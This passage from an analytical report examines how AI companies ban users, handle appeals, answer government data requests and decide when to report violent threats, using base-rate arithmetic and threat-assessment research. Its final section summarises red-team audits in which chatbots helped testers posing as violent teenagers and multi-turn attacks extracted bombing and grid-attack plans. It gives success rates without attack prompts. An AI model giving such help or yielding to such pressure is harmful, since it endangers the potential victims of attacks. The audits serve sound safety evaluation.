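| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

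Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't explain why on its page. Claude may have had many more users, and the company may have got better at detecting violations or stricter about them.

The share of bans that people appealed hardly changed, but appeals succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in those six months, ten times as many as in the previous eighteen months combined. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. One faulty detection rule could also have closed thousands of accounts in a single week, and a half-yearly total wouldn't show whether the mistakes came all at once or steadily.

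An angry article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), calculates that Anthropic banned more than 60,000 accounts a day and concludes that the company would rather punish ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender go. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an appeal can fail either when the company ignores a good argument or when the user did break the rules.

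The percentages are also approximate because the counts may not refer to the same accounts. Someone banned in December might appeal in January, and an appeal from late June might still have been undecided when Anthropic updated its page on 23 July. If many appeals were still undecided, the true success rate for early 2026 would be higher than 10.6 per cent.

### Why these rates don't measure mistakes

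The last column of the table would be an error rate only if everyone Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won. It therefore doesn't show that more than 99.6 per cent of the company's bans were right.

Most banned users don't appeal. Some open an account elsewhere, and others may never see the notice. Those who do appeal aren't typical of banned users. A developer whose business depends on Claude has a strong reason to appeal even if she broke the rules, while a student wrongly banned from a free account may not bother. Anthropic's own staff decide the appeals, and they may misread a conversation the same way as whoever banned the user.

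The latest figures fit very different numbers of mistakes, depending on what one assumes about appeals:

| Assumption | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrongly banned user appealed and won | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| Wrongly banned users were five times as likely to appeal as the rest, and reviewers caught every mistake | About 260,000 | 2.3% |
| The same, but reviewers caught only half the mistakes | About 580,000 | 5.1% |
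| Wrongly banned users were no more likely to appeal than the rest, and reviewers caught every mistake | About 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The middle rows seem more plausible than the first or last because people who were wrongly banned are probably more likely to complain, but the factor of five is a guess. All four rows also assume that reviewers never restored an account that deserved its ban.

Throwaway accounts make the overall rates even harder to interpret. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to spammers who open accounts in bulk and never appeal. All 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans would then come from the other 1.4 million accounts. About 28 per cent of banned ordinary users would have appealed, and 3 per cent would have got their accounts back, about eight times the published reversal rate.

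These are all estimates of false positives. A company could have none of its bans overturned on appeal and still miss most of the dangerous people using its model, because the users it misses have no ban to appeal.

### What a ban can mean

A ban does not necessarily mean that someone did something harmful. Anthropic (2025) cited only its usage policy when describing its enforcement for early 2025. For the second half of that year, Anthropic (2026) also cited breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions.

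That could mean Anthropic started counting more kinds of ban, or only that it described the old count more fully. The new wording can't explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic was already using it when the total was 1.45 million.

Stricter enforcement of the regional rules might explain part of the jump. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from unsupported regions such as China kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. An engineer in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet breaks the regional rules, and her ban counts the same in the total as a ban on a man who wants to poison his brother.

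The number of accounts is also a poor measure of an operation's size. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. If Anthropic banned all of those accounts in the first half of 2026, these three companies were responsible for about 0.2 per cent of the total, so most of the bans must have had other causes.

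Anthropic has given investors a different measure, the share of its revenue that came from customers who broke its rules. It estimated this share at 5 to 7 per cent for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. At least some rule-breakers are therefore paying customers, so stricter enforcement costs Anthropic money, as the company warned investors. The estimate doesn't separate fraudsters from businesses in the wrong country.

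Anthropic's half-yearly page doesn't break down bans by policy category, severity or reason. It also doesn't count warnings, suspensions or throttled accounts, though Anthropic lists these as possible responses. If the company started banning accounts it would previously have warned, readers would see the number of bans rise without knowing that warnings had fallen.

The company can break down its figures, as it did with its child safety reports for the same half-year. Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 were about other kinds of abuse, such as grooming.

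### What the EU reports contain

The DSA requires a more useful breakdown, in standard spreadsheets that sort companies' moderation decisions by type of illegal content or rule violation, detection method, and restriction imposed. Companies also report on complaints and how long they took to act. The spreadsheets don't sort decisions by severity, so a death threat and an insult could end up in the same row.

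The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their spreadsheets explain what the numbers cover but contain almost no numbers themselves. The two companies' reports differ in scope:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–December 2025 | May–December 2025 |
| Services | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator | Some features of Claude.ai |
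| Area | EU | EU |

Anthropic's data also includes web addresses that its search provider blocked at its direction. Unlike a ban, blocking an illegal website in search results doesn't punish any user. Anthropic says the standard format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

OpenAI's spreadsheets can show more than one action for a single piece of content. If someone publishes a custom version of ChatGPT for writing phishing emails, and OpenAI removes it and closes the account, the data shows two actions. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so a user it warned on Monday and banned on Friday would appear as both a suspension and a termination.

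OpenAI groups its figures on user reports by the category the user chose. If someone reports a shared chat as hate speech and OpenAI decides it is a scam, the table of reports still lists it under hate speech.

The response times can mislead too. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for every subcategory and publishes the median of those medians, without weighting by the number of reports. Suppose a category had two subcategories with ten reports each and medians of one and two hours, and a third with 1,000 reports and a median of fifty hours. OpenAI would publish two hours for the category, although at least half of the 1,000 reports in the third subcategory took fifty hours or more.

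In its report for 2024, which covers 17 February to the end of the year, OpenAI says that all the moderation it did on its own initiative was under its terms. It explains that it checks content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the content passes and someone has alleged that it is illegal. The report therefore shows no illegal content that OpenAI found by itself, even though the company was removing CSAM.

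That report has a section on accuracy but gives no error rate for bans. It cites a 42 per cent improvement in a moderation model, on an internal test that combines the share of the model's flags that are right with the share of violations it catches. The report doesn't give the starting score, so readers can't work out how accurate the model is. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71, or from roughly 0.20 to 0.28. OpenAI cites this model for moderating custom GPTs, not for banning people.

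### Government data requests

OpenAI's main transparency page, a summary for January to June 2026, covers government requests and child safety reports but gives no totals for bans, appeals or overturned decisions. The EU spreadsheets come closest to providing these figures, since in 2024 they covered ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI closed over content, but only in the EU.

OpenAI's count of government data requests goes back further. Content requests ask for chats and files, and non-content requests ask for account details.

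| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI received 71 police requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many. Police have apparently learned that chats can be used as evidence. The increase doesn't show that misuse rose, because police may also request data from the account of a murder victim.

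In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed some data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. One in ten is surprisingly low for cases in which the police say a life may be at risk. OpenAI's report doesn't give reasons, but the other nine requests may not have met its standard or matched an account.

Companies report national security requests separately, and US law lets them publish the numbers only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so the true number could be zero, or it could exceed the total number of content requests for the same period.

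### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of these four companies seems to publish totals of bans, appeals and overturns for its AI assistant, though they publish a lot about their older services. Google's DSA report for January to June 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but doesn't list Gemini. Meta reports on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft reports on Bing and LinkedIn.

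The social network X, where many people use Grok, also publishes a DSA report. But a count of suspended X accounts would mostly cover people who posted something themselves, so it would be a poor guide to how xAI treats people who misuse Grok.

The EU asks for more frequent reports from services it has designated as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. That partly explains why a shopping service can have more detailed figures than a chatbot. It explains less in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI reports in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, about four times the threshold.

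### Comparing the companies

The fairest comparison is between the government requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received from July to December 2025, because the figures cover the same period and use similar definitions. OpenAI received 309, not counting national security requests, and Anthropic received 22. ChatGPT is much more popular than Claude, so the difference doesn't mean that ChatGPT users are more often suspects.

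Anthropic disclosed data for 7 of the 20 non-content requests it received, or 35 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for OpenAI. The gap is probably too large to be chance, even with so few requests. Anthropic may resist more often, but it also tells agencies to ask its customers directly where possible. A company with many business customers could turn down more requests this way without being stricter. The two companies' account totals aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts the accounts that the requests concerned and OpenAI counts only those whose data it disclosed.

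Both companies also count their child safety reports in the same unit for early 2026, but these totals, like the earlier figures, depend heavily on how hard each company looks.

Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's ban rates would require the number of bans and users at each company. OpenAI's published EU user figure covers only search, and Anthropic has said only that its EU audience was "well below" the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025. Even with better figures, a high ban rate could mean that a company has more users who misuse its products, stricter rules or better detection, or that it makes more mistakes.

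## Do the sanctions follow real harm and intent?

Sanctions follow real harm and intent only roughly. The responses look right at the extremes, where a request for a fake review gets a refusal and a man who names his victim and claims to own a gun gets a visit from the police. In between, companies must judge from text what a user means and whether he will act on it. The research on both tasks is discouraging, and some sanctions have little to do with harm.

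### What following harm would mean

Sanctions follow harm if greater expected harm brings a stronger response and similar cases get similar responses. Expected harm is the severity of an act multiplied by its likelihood, so a 1 in 100 chance that someone will kill ten people counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance that they will kill one.

Intent matters for two reasons. People who want to hurt someone are more likely to do it, so intent raises the expected harm. Intent also affects what a person deserves. Expected harm is reason enough to leave a dose out of an answer, but a ban is closer to a punishment, so it should also require some sign that the user meant harm or didn't care whether it happened.

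Consistent treatment means the same chat should get the same response, no matter who reviews it or what has been in the news that month.

### Ninety attackers among 900 million users

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly flags harmless people. In an invented example, a company has 900 million users, 90 of whom will attack someone. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That is about 89 attackers and 900,000 harmless people, so about one flag in 10,000 is right.

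If a second review is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it would confirm about 88 of the attackers and 900 of the harmless users. About one in eleven of those confirmed would be an attacker, which would justify a careful investigation but hardly a raid.

In practice, the two reviews don't make independent mistakes, because a chat that misleads the detector, such as a crime novelist's, can also mislead a human reviewer. Suppose 1 per cent of the wrongly flagged users, or 9,000 people, write things that look just like real plans. If the second review wrongly confirms half of them and is as accurate as before on everyone else, about 5,400 harmless people remain flagged instead of 900.

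| Stage | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 89 | 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second review with independent mistakes | 88 | 900 | 1 in 11 |
| Second review with overlapping mistakes | 88 | 5,400 | 1 in 62 |

Cases that people disagree about also appear to be harder for language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators. The models' agreement with a third person averaged about 0.89, where 1 is perfect, on texts that two other people agreed about, but only 0.66 on texts that those two disagreed about. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the disputed texts. Another reviewer reading the same chat is therefore least helpful in hard cases, which are the ones where the company most needs help.

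Someone with different information can help more. The police in Tumbler Ridge, for example, knew about the guns in the attacker's home.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen chats without seeing how a language model had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, but also five of the other 594, so only 6 of its 11 flags were right. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. Six cases are also too few to establish that the model rarely misses anyone, and the researchers estimate that it might catch as few as 54 per cent of cases.

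That model was used to detect something that appeared in one chat in a hundred. At the same false-alarm rate, a company looking for 90 attackers among 900 million users would wrongly flag about 7.6 million people, even if it checked only one chat per user.

### What attackers reveal beforehand

The detector in the invented example catches 99 per cent of attackers, which is possible only if nearly all of them reveal their intent beforehand. Researchers call it "leakage" when someone tells a third party that they intend to do harm. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage in the histories of 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019.

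Leakage occurred in 79 cases, or 46.5 per cent. Only 35 of those people had specifically threatened a shooting, while the others had talked about violence in more general terms. Leakage was much more common among attackers aged 20 or younger (18 of 21) and those who attacked primary or secondary schools (12 of 13).

If the 90 invented attackers behaved like these 170, and told a chatbot whatever they told anyone else, about 42 would reveal an intention to do harm and about 19 would mention a shooting. A company that waited for a specific plan would miss nearly four in five of the attackers. The real share who disclose their intentions could be higher, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a colleague, or lower, because most of the leakage that Peterson and colleagues found happened face to face.

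A reviewer also needs to know how many of the people who say such things go on to attack. A study of attackers can't show that. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* comes closer, because it starts with 77 teenagers who had threatened a school massacre. According to their files, 14 had a clear intention to carry it out and 20 had made preparations. Only three were joking, but teachers and friends had probably ignored the more obvious jokes, so the teenagers who made them never got a file.

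The timing of leakage also fits badly with a test of imminence. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of killings by current or former partners, found that perpetrators expressed their intention anywhere from a day to two years beforehand, and few reviewers would call a killing imminent two years ahead. The share who did so ranged from 16 to 97 per cent across studies, so the studies probably measured different things. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* found only one post by the Pittsburgh attacker that counted as leakage, and he made it about a minute before he started, which left no time for a referral.

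### Why reviewers look for a target, means and timing

Specific details are the usual signs of a serious threat because they suggest planning. Guidance from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock lists the victim, the reason, the weapon, the date and place, and any preparations. It adds that nonsensical details may point to a less serious threat. Texas State University Police's *classification of threat risk levels* reserves the highest level for threats that are direct, specific and plausible, and that suggest concrete steps such as practising with a weapon or watching the victim. It adapts criteria from the work of Mary O'Toole, who wrote *School Shooter* (O'Toole, 2000), an FBI guide to assessing threats in schools.

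The signs make sense for a threat that someone shouts at a colleague, but they work less well with a chatbot, because fiction is full of details. A thriller writer needs a victim, a weapon and a time of day, and may ask ChatGPT to check that the plan would work. A dangerous user may only rant. Details that connect the chat to the real world, such as the name of the user's old school or a receipt for a gun, should therefore count for more.

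Adding up the signs mechanically would also be a mistake. The US Justice Department's COPS Office publishes a checklist for judging whether a school threat is credible and imminent, and tells users that there is no right number of "yes" answers. One answer can matter more than ten others, as when a boy has already hidden a gun in his locker.

### How well professionals predict violence

Professionals predict violence better than chance, but not well enough for a prediction to be safe to act on alone. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 36 tools for predicting which patients would offend after leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. For violent offences, they could calculate average scores for four tools, and these ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The score is the chance that a tool ranks a person who later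 became violent above one who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the nine studies that reported it, 30 to 74 per cent of the people a tool classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence.

Those percentages would be far lower among chatbot users. About 12 per cent of patients leaving such hospitals are convicted of a new violent offence within two years, while the invented company is looking for one person in ten million. Hospital staff can also interview the patient and read years of records, whereas a company's reviewers have only the chats. Those chats may, however, be franker than anything a patient tells a psychiatrist.

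There is less evidence on political violence. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies of six tools. No study tested whether a tool could predict violence before it happened, because all of them started with people whose outcomes were already known. Assessors using the same tool agreed well in research settings, but in one of two studies of everyday practice their agreement was as low as 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that nobody should base an important security decision on these tools alone.

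OpenAI's "structured criteria" for high-risk cases are presumably a similar tool, and the company doesn't seem to have published a test of how well they work. Its usage policy sensibly bars customers from predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". OpenAI's own reviewers instead judge what a user has written, but they would come close to doing what the policy forbids if they treated a user's age or diagnosis as evidence of danger.

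### Reading intent from a chat

A reviewer has to decide what a user intends before predicting what the user will do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) classifies intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. Most of the difficulty is in the unclear cases. One of the paper's examples is a request for code to get back into one's own account, which would work just as well on someone else's.

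People often disagree about a user's intent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared how people and language models judged intent in conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three human raters were not unanimous in about 30 per cent of conversations about non-violent crime, compared with about 8 per cent for three models using the same written definitions. For harassment, the figures were 4.3 per cent for the people and 3.8 per cent for the models.

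Models' consistency is an advantage if the aim is to treat like cases alike. Whether OpenAI bans or warns a user it suspects of fraud shouldn't depend on who is working that evening. But three models can also make the same mistake, which is then harder to notice because nobody objects.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) measured mistakes more directly by having 20 models sort 2,123 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, into eight kinds of harm and a harmless category. The best model sorted 86 per cent correctly and the worst 26 per cent. The models wrongly flagged between 3 and 90 per cent of the 465 harmless chats. The model with the fewest false alarms, a small version of Qwen3, still sorted only about 53 per cent of all the chats correctly.

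The study probably makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary chats, because Ren and colleagues chose conversations that several models had already flagged, and even the harmless ones looked suspicious. The study relied on one human annotator, who revised some labels after seeing the models' answers. It mostly tested whether models could recognise harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which is easier than inferring what a user plans to do. Newer models may do better.

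Fiction caused some of the false alarms. In one harmless chat, the user and Replika act out a scene in which a man drags the user away to be a sacrifice and his group then turns on itself. Some models classed the chat as physical aggression. A person would probably recognise it as fiction, but might find that harder if the user had set the scene in a real school.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) tries to handle such cases by listing exceptions. Its rule for identifying violent intent covers threats, plans and requests for methods, but excludes games, fiction, roleplay, metaphor and past intentions. Yet one of its examples of real intent is an outburst that some unnamed "swine" will die, which could easily be just anger. The rule also excludes pasted documents that the user has addressed to someone else. That is reasonable for a researcher counting messages,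 but a company that copied the rule would miss a man who pasted in a death threat to his ex-wife and asked for its spelling to be corrected.

Jokes and diaries are hard to judge because they can contain exactly the same words as a threat, as in the two cases that Anthropic reported to the police. A friend could hear the tone or ask a question. A reviewer can look at earlier messages, if there are any, which might show that the user makes the same joke every week.

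A company can recognise research more easily if it knows who the user is. Someone who asks for examples of extremist recruitment messages could be a recruiter or a doctoral student, and an account belonging to a university department is decent evidence that it's a student. Judging users by their affiliation is less fair to a journalist working alone, who would have to rely on the reviewer believing her.

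Mental illness can lead to both false alarms and missed danger. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who fears he will stab his wife looks dangerous but almost certainly isn't. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, with red meaning "about to do it". The product's safety classifier missed the later messages in code. Peterson and colleagues found that among 51 shooters whose crimes involved psychosis, only 17 had leaked their plans. Companies that wait for a clear statement would miss most people like them, but they can't treat psychosis itself as the warning sign instead, because most people with psychosis never attack anyone.

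### Rules that protect the business

Even if companies could judge intent perfectly, some of their sanctions wouldn't follow harm, because some of their rules have another purpose. The clearest example is OpenAI's ban on using its models to train competing ones. The ban covers a freelancer who scores answers for a rival's training data, even if she never trains a model herself. She can lose her account, as can the man who wanted a threatening note.

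OpenAI cites a real risk, that someone could copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, but its ban doesn't follow that risk closely. The ban applies to training models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. It therefore covers a rival with excellent safeguards but may not cover a dangerous specialised model that doesn't compete with ChatGPT. If safety were the main concern, the rule would depend on the new model's safeguards rather than on whether it competes with OpenAI's models.

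The rule is still legitimate, because a company is entitled to protect its business and closing an account is a normal response to a broken contract. Anthropic's bans on users in countries it doesn't serve are similar. Such rules become a problem when enforcing them takes investigators away from looking for people who threaten their wives.

### Harm that is hard to detect

Companies will tend to punish what their tools can find. Ren and colleagues measured how often each of 20 models was right when it put a chat in a particular category. Only one model scored below 80 per cent for sexual behaviour and only two for drugs and alcohol, but 14 did for physical aggression and all 20 did for manipulation.

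Manipulation may lack the telltale words that mark requests about explicit sex or drugs. A husband might politely ask every evening for a message that will make his wife doubt her own memory, without ever using a threat or an obscene word. Two adults writing a crude sex scene would be flagged far more often, although they are hurting nobody.

A company can set a high bar for flagging manipulation, which makes its flags more reliable but misses many cases, or it can try to catch those cases with a lot of human review. Either way, the number of sanctions in each category depends partly on how easy that category is to detect. For CSAM files that investigators have seen before, one of the worst kinds of content also happens to be one of the easiest to match.

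Reviewing only flagged cases won't reveal the harm a system misses. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a test of detectors for psychological harm, acknowledges that it couldn't estimate how many cases its detectors had missed, because people had reviewed only what the detectors flagged. A company that judges its own system this way could conclude that the system works well while users it never flagged continue to cause harm.

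### Sanctions that don't stop the harm

A ban works best when the model supplies something the user needs. A scammer who relies on ChatGPT to write in Indonesian loses time and money when OpenAI closes his accounts, even if he returns a week later. But banning someone who already has a gun doesn't take away anything he needs for an attack. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also had a second account, so the ban may not have interrupted her conversations for long.

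For someone like that, a company's strongest sanction may prevent less harm than a much milder measure aimed at the danger itself. Many US states let a court temporarily take guns away from a person who seems likely to do harm with them. *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order* examined 683 such cases in California, most of which involved threats against other people. More than three quarters of the people had a gun, and arrests became less common after the orders. Some of that decline may be because crises pass, but an order at least removes the weapon. OpenAI can't issue one, and the police can ask for one only if they hear about the threat.

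Punishment may also make things worse. Peterson and colleagues found more leakage of plans among shooters who had previously been suicidal or had counselling, which they interpret as a cry for help. They warn that criminal charges could deepen the crisis and that a bad response could discourage people from revealing their plans. Their data can't prove this because it covers only people whom nobody stopped, but the risk is a good reason not to end a conversation with only a ban notice.

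One alternative is to offer help. ThroughLine, a company that already directs users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to crisis services, is considering a similar service for users who show signs of violent extremism, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected* (2026) describes a tool that would connect these users with people as well as a chatbot. Some committed extremists would ignore the offer, but others might talk. Offering support also does little harm when a user is flagged by mistake, so it suits a system that produces so many false alarms.

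### Pressure after scandals

Companies also change their responses after public failures. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account but did not report it to police. OpenAI now says it would report the account, so two users who wrote the same things a year apart could get different treatment.

That may simply be an improvement, and OpenAI seems to have started work on it before the attack. A company should learn from a terrible mistake, but it is more likely to hear about a missed attacker than a wrongful report. When it misses an attacker, the case leads the news and 37 plaintiffs sue, whereas a horror writer wrongly reported to the police may get a visit and an apology and be too embarrassed to tell anyone. A company that responds only to the failures it hears about will keep lowering its threshold for reporting users, even after the extra reports have stopped helping.

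Scandals also affect which harms get attention. xAI blocked Grok from undressing real people within weeks of a worldwide outcry. Private harms, such as the husband's messages to his wife, don't draw that kind of public pressure.

### Privacy and public safety

The dispute over wider reporting is partly about these error rates and partly about what people are willing to accept to prevent a killing.

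Supporters of wider reporting include the Tumbler Ridge families and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, who wants a legal threshold for alerting the authorities. Their best argument is that the company may be the only one that knows about a danger. In the case of the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend, OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, concludes that OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm. Some police agencies also argue that it is better to act on an imperfect signal than to miss a serious danger.

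According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's proposed PAUSE Act would require a companion chatbot to respond to any user statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others. The chatbot would first display a warning and refer the user to a crisis line. A second such statement would trigger the next step set out in the bill.

Privacy and civil liberties advocates argue against wider reporting. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (Route Fifty, 2026; also published by Techdirt, 2026) argues that a lower threshold exposes more people to police attention. It mentions Taki Allen, a Maryland teenager whom armed officers handcuffed after an AI camera system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. The article also objects that agencies and suppliers set these thresholds quietly, whereas doctors openly debate how many false alarms a medical test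 should produce.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, writes that any assessment has little power to predict suicide or self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that new state laws require methods that may not work well on indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts, and can conflict with privacy rules.

Wider reporting could also stop people from telling chatbots about violent thoughts, as it could with suicidal thoughts. Companies would then miss the warning signs that the public-safety side wants them to find. So both sides have an interest in keeping reports rare enough that people still disclose these thoughts.

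Police capacity is also limited. The U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) reports that the force investigated 14,938 threats and other worrying communications in 2025, up from 9,474 the year before. The Secret Service had investigated roughly 10,000 threat cases by July 2026, and Axios' *Secret Service threat cases soar 40%* (2026) reports that the increase could strain its other work. At the 2025 rate, the 900,000 false flags in the invented example would equal about sixty years of the Capitol Police's caseload. The 5,400 that survive a second review would still equal more than a third of the force's 2025 cases.

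Suppose the company reports all 5,400 of those harmless people along with the 88 attackers, and the police prevent a quarter of the attacks. The police would stop 22 attacks and make about 245 needless visits for each attack they stopped. Many people would accept that if each visit were a ten-minute talk with a trained officer. If the police sent armed teams instead, and one visit in 500 ended in a serious injury, about 11 harmless people would get hurt. The case for wider reporting therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a report, which the AI company doesn't control.

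NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes a compromise in which companies would refer a case to the police only after a human reviewer had found a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. They could use their own judgement about less clear cases and might direct some users to 988, the US crisis line. They would also have to publish a policy on violent threats and follow it, but they wouldn't have a general duty to monitor users.

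The NYU proposal would keep the number of reports low and give users fair notice. Its weak point is the word "specific". More than half of the shooters who leaked their plans in Peterson and colleagues' data never specifically threatened a shooting, and OpenAI has stopped relying on a stated target, means and timing for much the same reason. A company could still choose to report someone who writes about gun violence for days without naming a place, but it wouldn't have to. The Tumbler Ridge account might have fallen into that category, leaving OpenAI's staff with the same choice they faced in June 2025.

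## How could an outsider audit these decisions?

An outsider can pose as a user to check how a chatbot responds and, in some cases, whether an alert reaches a parent. Bans and police referrals are much harder to check this way, because most of the evidence is in the company's records. Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of those decisions.

### Tests of the answers

In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys interested in violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten, which included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI. The testers used 18 scenarios, such as school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, and included clues about the user's motive in the prompts. Many of the questions would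 be harmless without those clues. For example, a new pupil might want a high school campus map, but ChatGPT gave one to a user who had shown an interest in school violence.

CCDH published the results in March 2026. On average, the chatbots helped about three quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12 per cent of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

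Four of the companies replied that they had since made changes. Meta told CNN that it had made a fix but didn't describe it, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Others said only that they regularly evaluate their safety protocols, and Character.AI replied that its platform has prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional. If the four companies did improve their chatbots, the figures were already partly out of date when they were published.

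The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy used a harder test in its June 2026 audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. It ran 420 attacks, each pressing for harmful material over several messages, and obtained the material in full in 145 of them (35 per cent). The researchers took their categories of harm from Canada's Bill C-34 but left out CSAM because of its legal status. Through the API, the attacks succeeded 62 per cent of the time against both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 2 per cent against Claude. In the public apps, they succeeded 67 per cent of the time against Gemini, 38 per cent against ChatGPT and 5 per cent against Meta AI.

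An auditor has to record which model produced each answer and try the same cases in several languages. ChatGPT's app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the researchers had tested through the API, so they couldn't tell whether the app's lower rate was due to its extra safeguards or the different model. Language also affected the results: 77 per cent of the attacks succeeded against one Gemini model in English, but only 47 per cent did in French.

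In May 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours they had two plans for deadly bombings and two for attacks on the power grid. They also saw some enforcement, almost by accident. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one chatbot locked the GAO's account, but only after providing the information, and that another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. Raw Story doesn't mention any company contacting the police.

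The companies objected that the GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. That limits what the test can show about how much a chatbot helps an attacker, but it doesn't affect whether a company should notice someone planning a bombing. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, added that the GAO had used a paid American account, which has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. The same prompt may therefore get a different response on another kind of account, so an auditor would need to test several.

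Testing a chatbot's answers doesn't show whether the company makes good decisions about the user afterwards. The chatbot might give terrible advice to someone the company bans an hour later, or refuse a request in a chat that nobody at the company ever reads. The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge account, for example, is about the decision not to call the police, which a test of ChatGPT's answers wouldn't have covered.

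### Tests of alerts to parents

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about media, has tested whether parents are alerted when teenagers discuss self-harm with ChatGPT. Its researchers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert.

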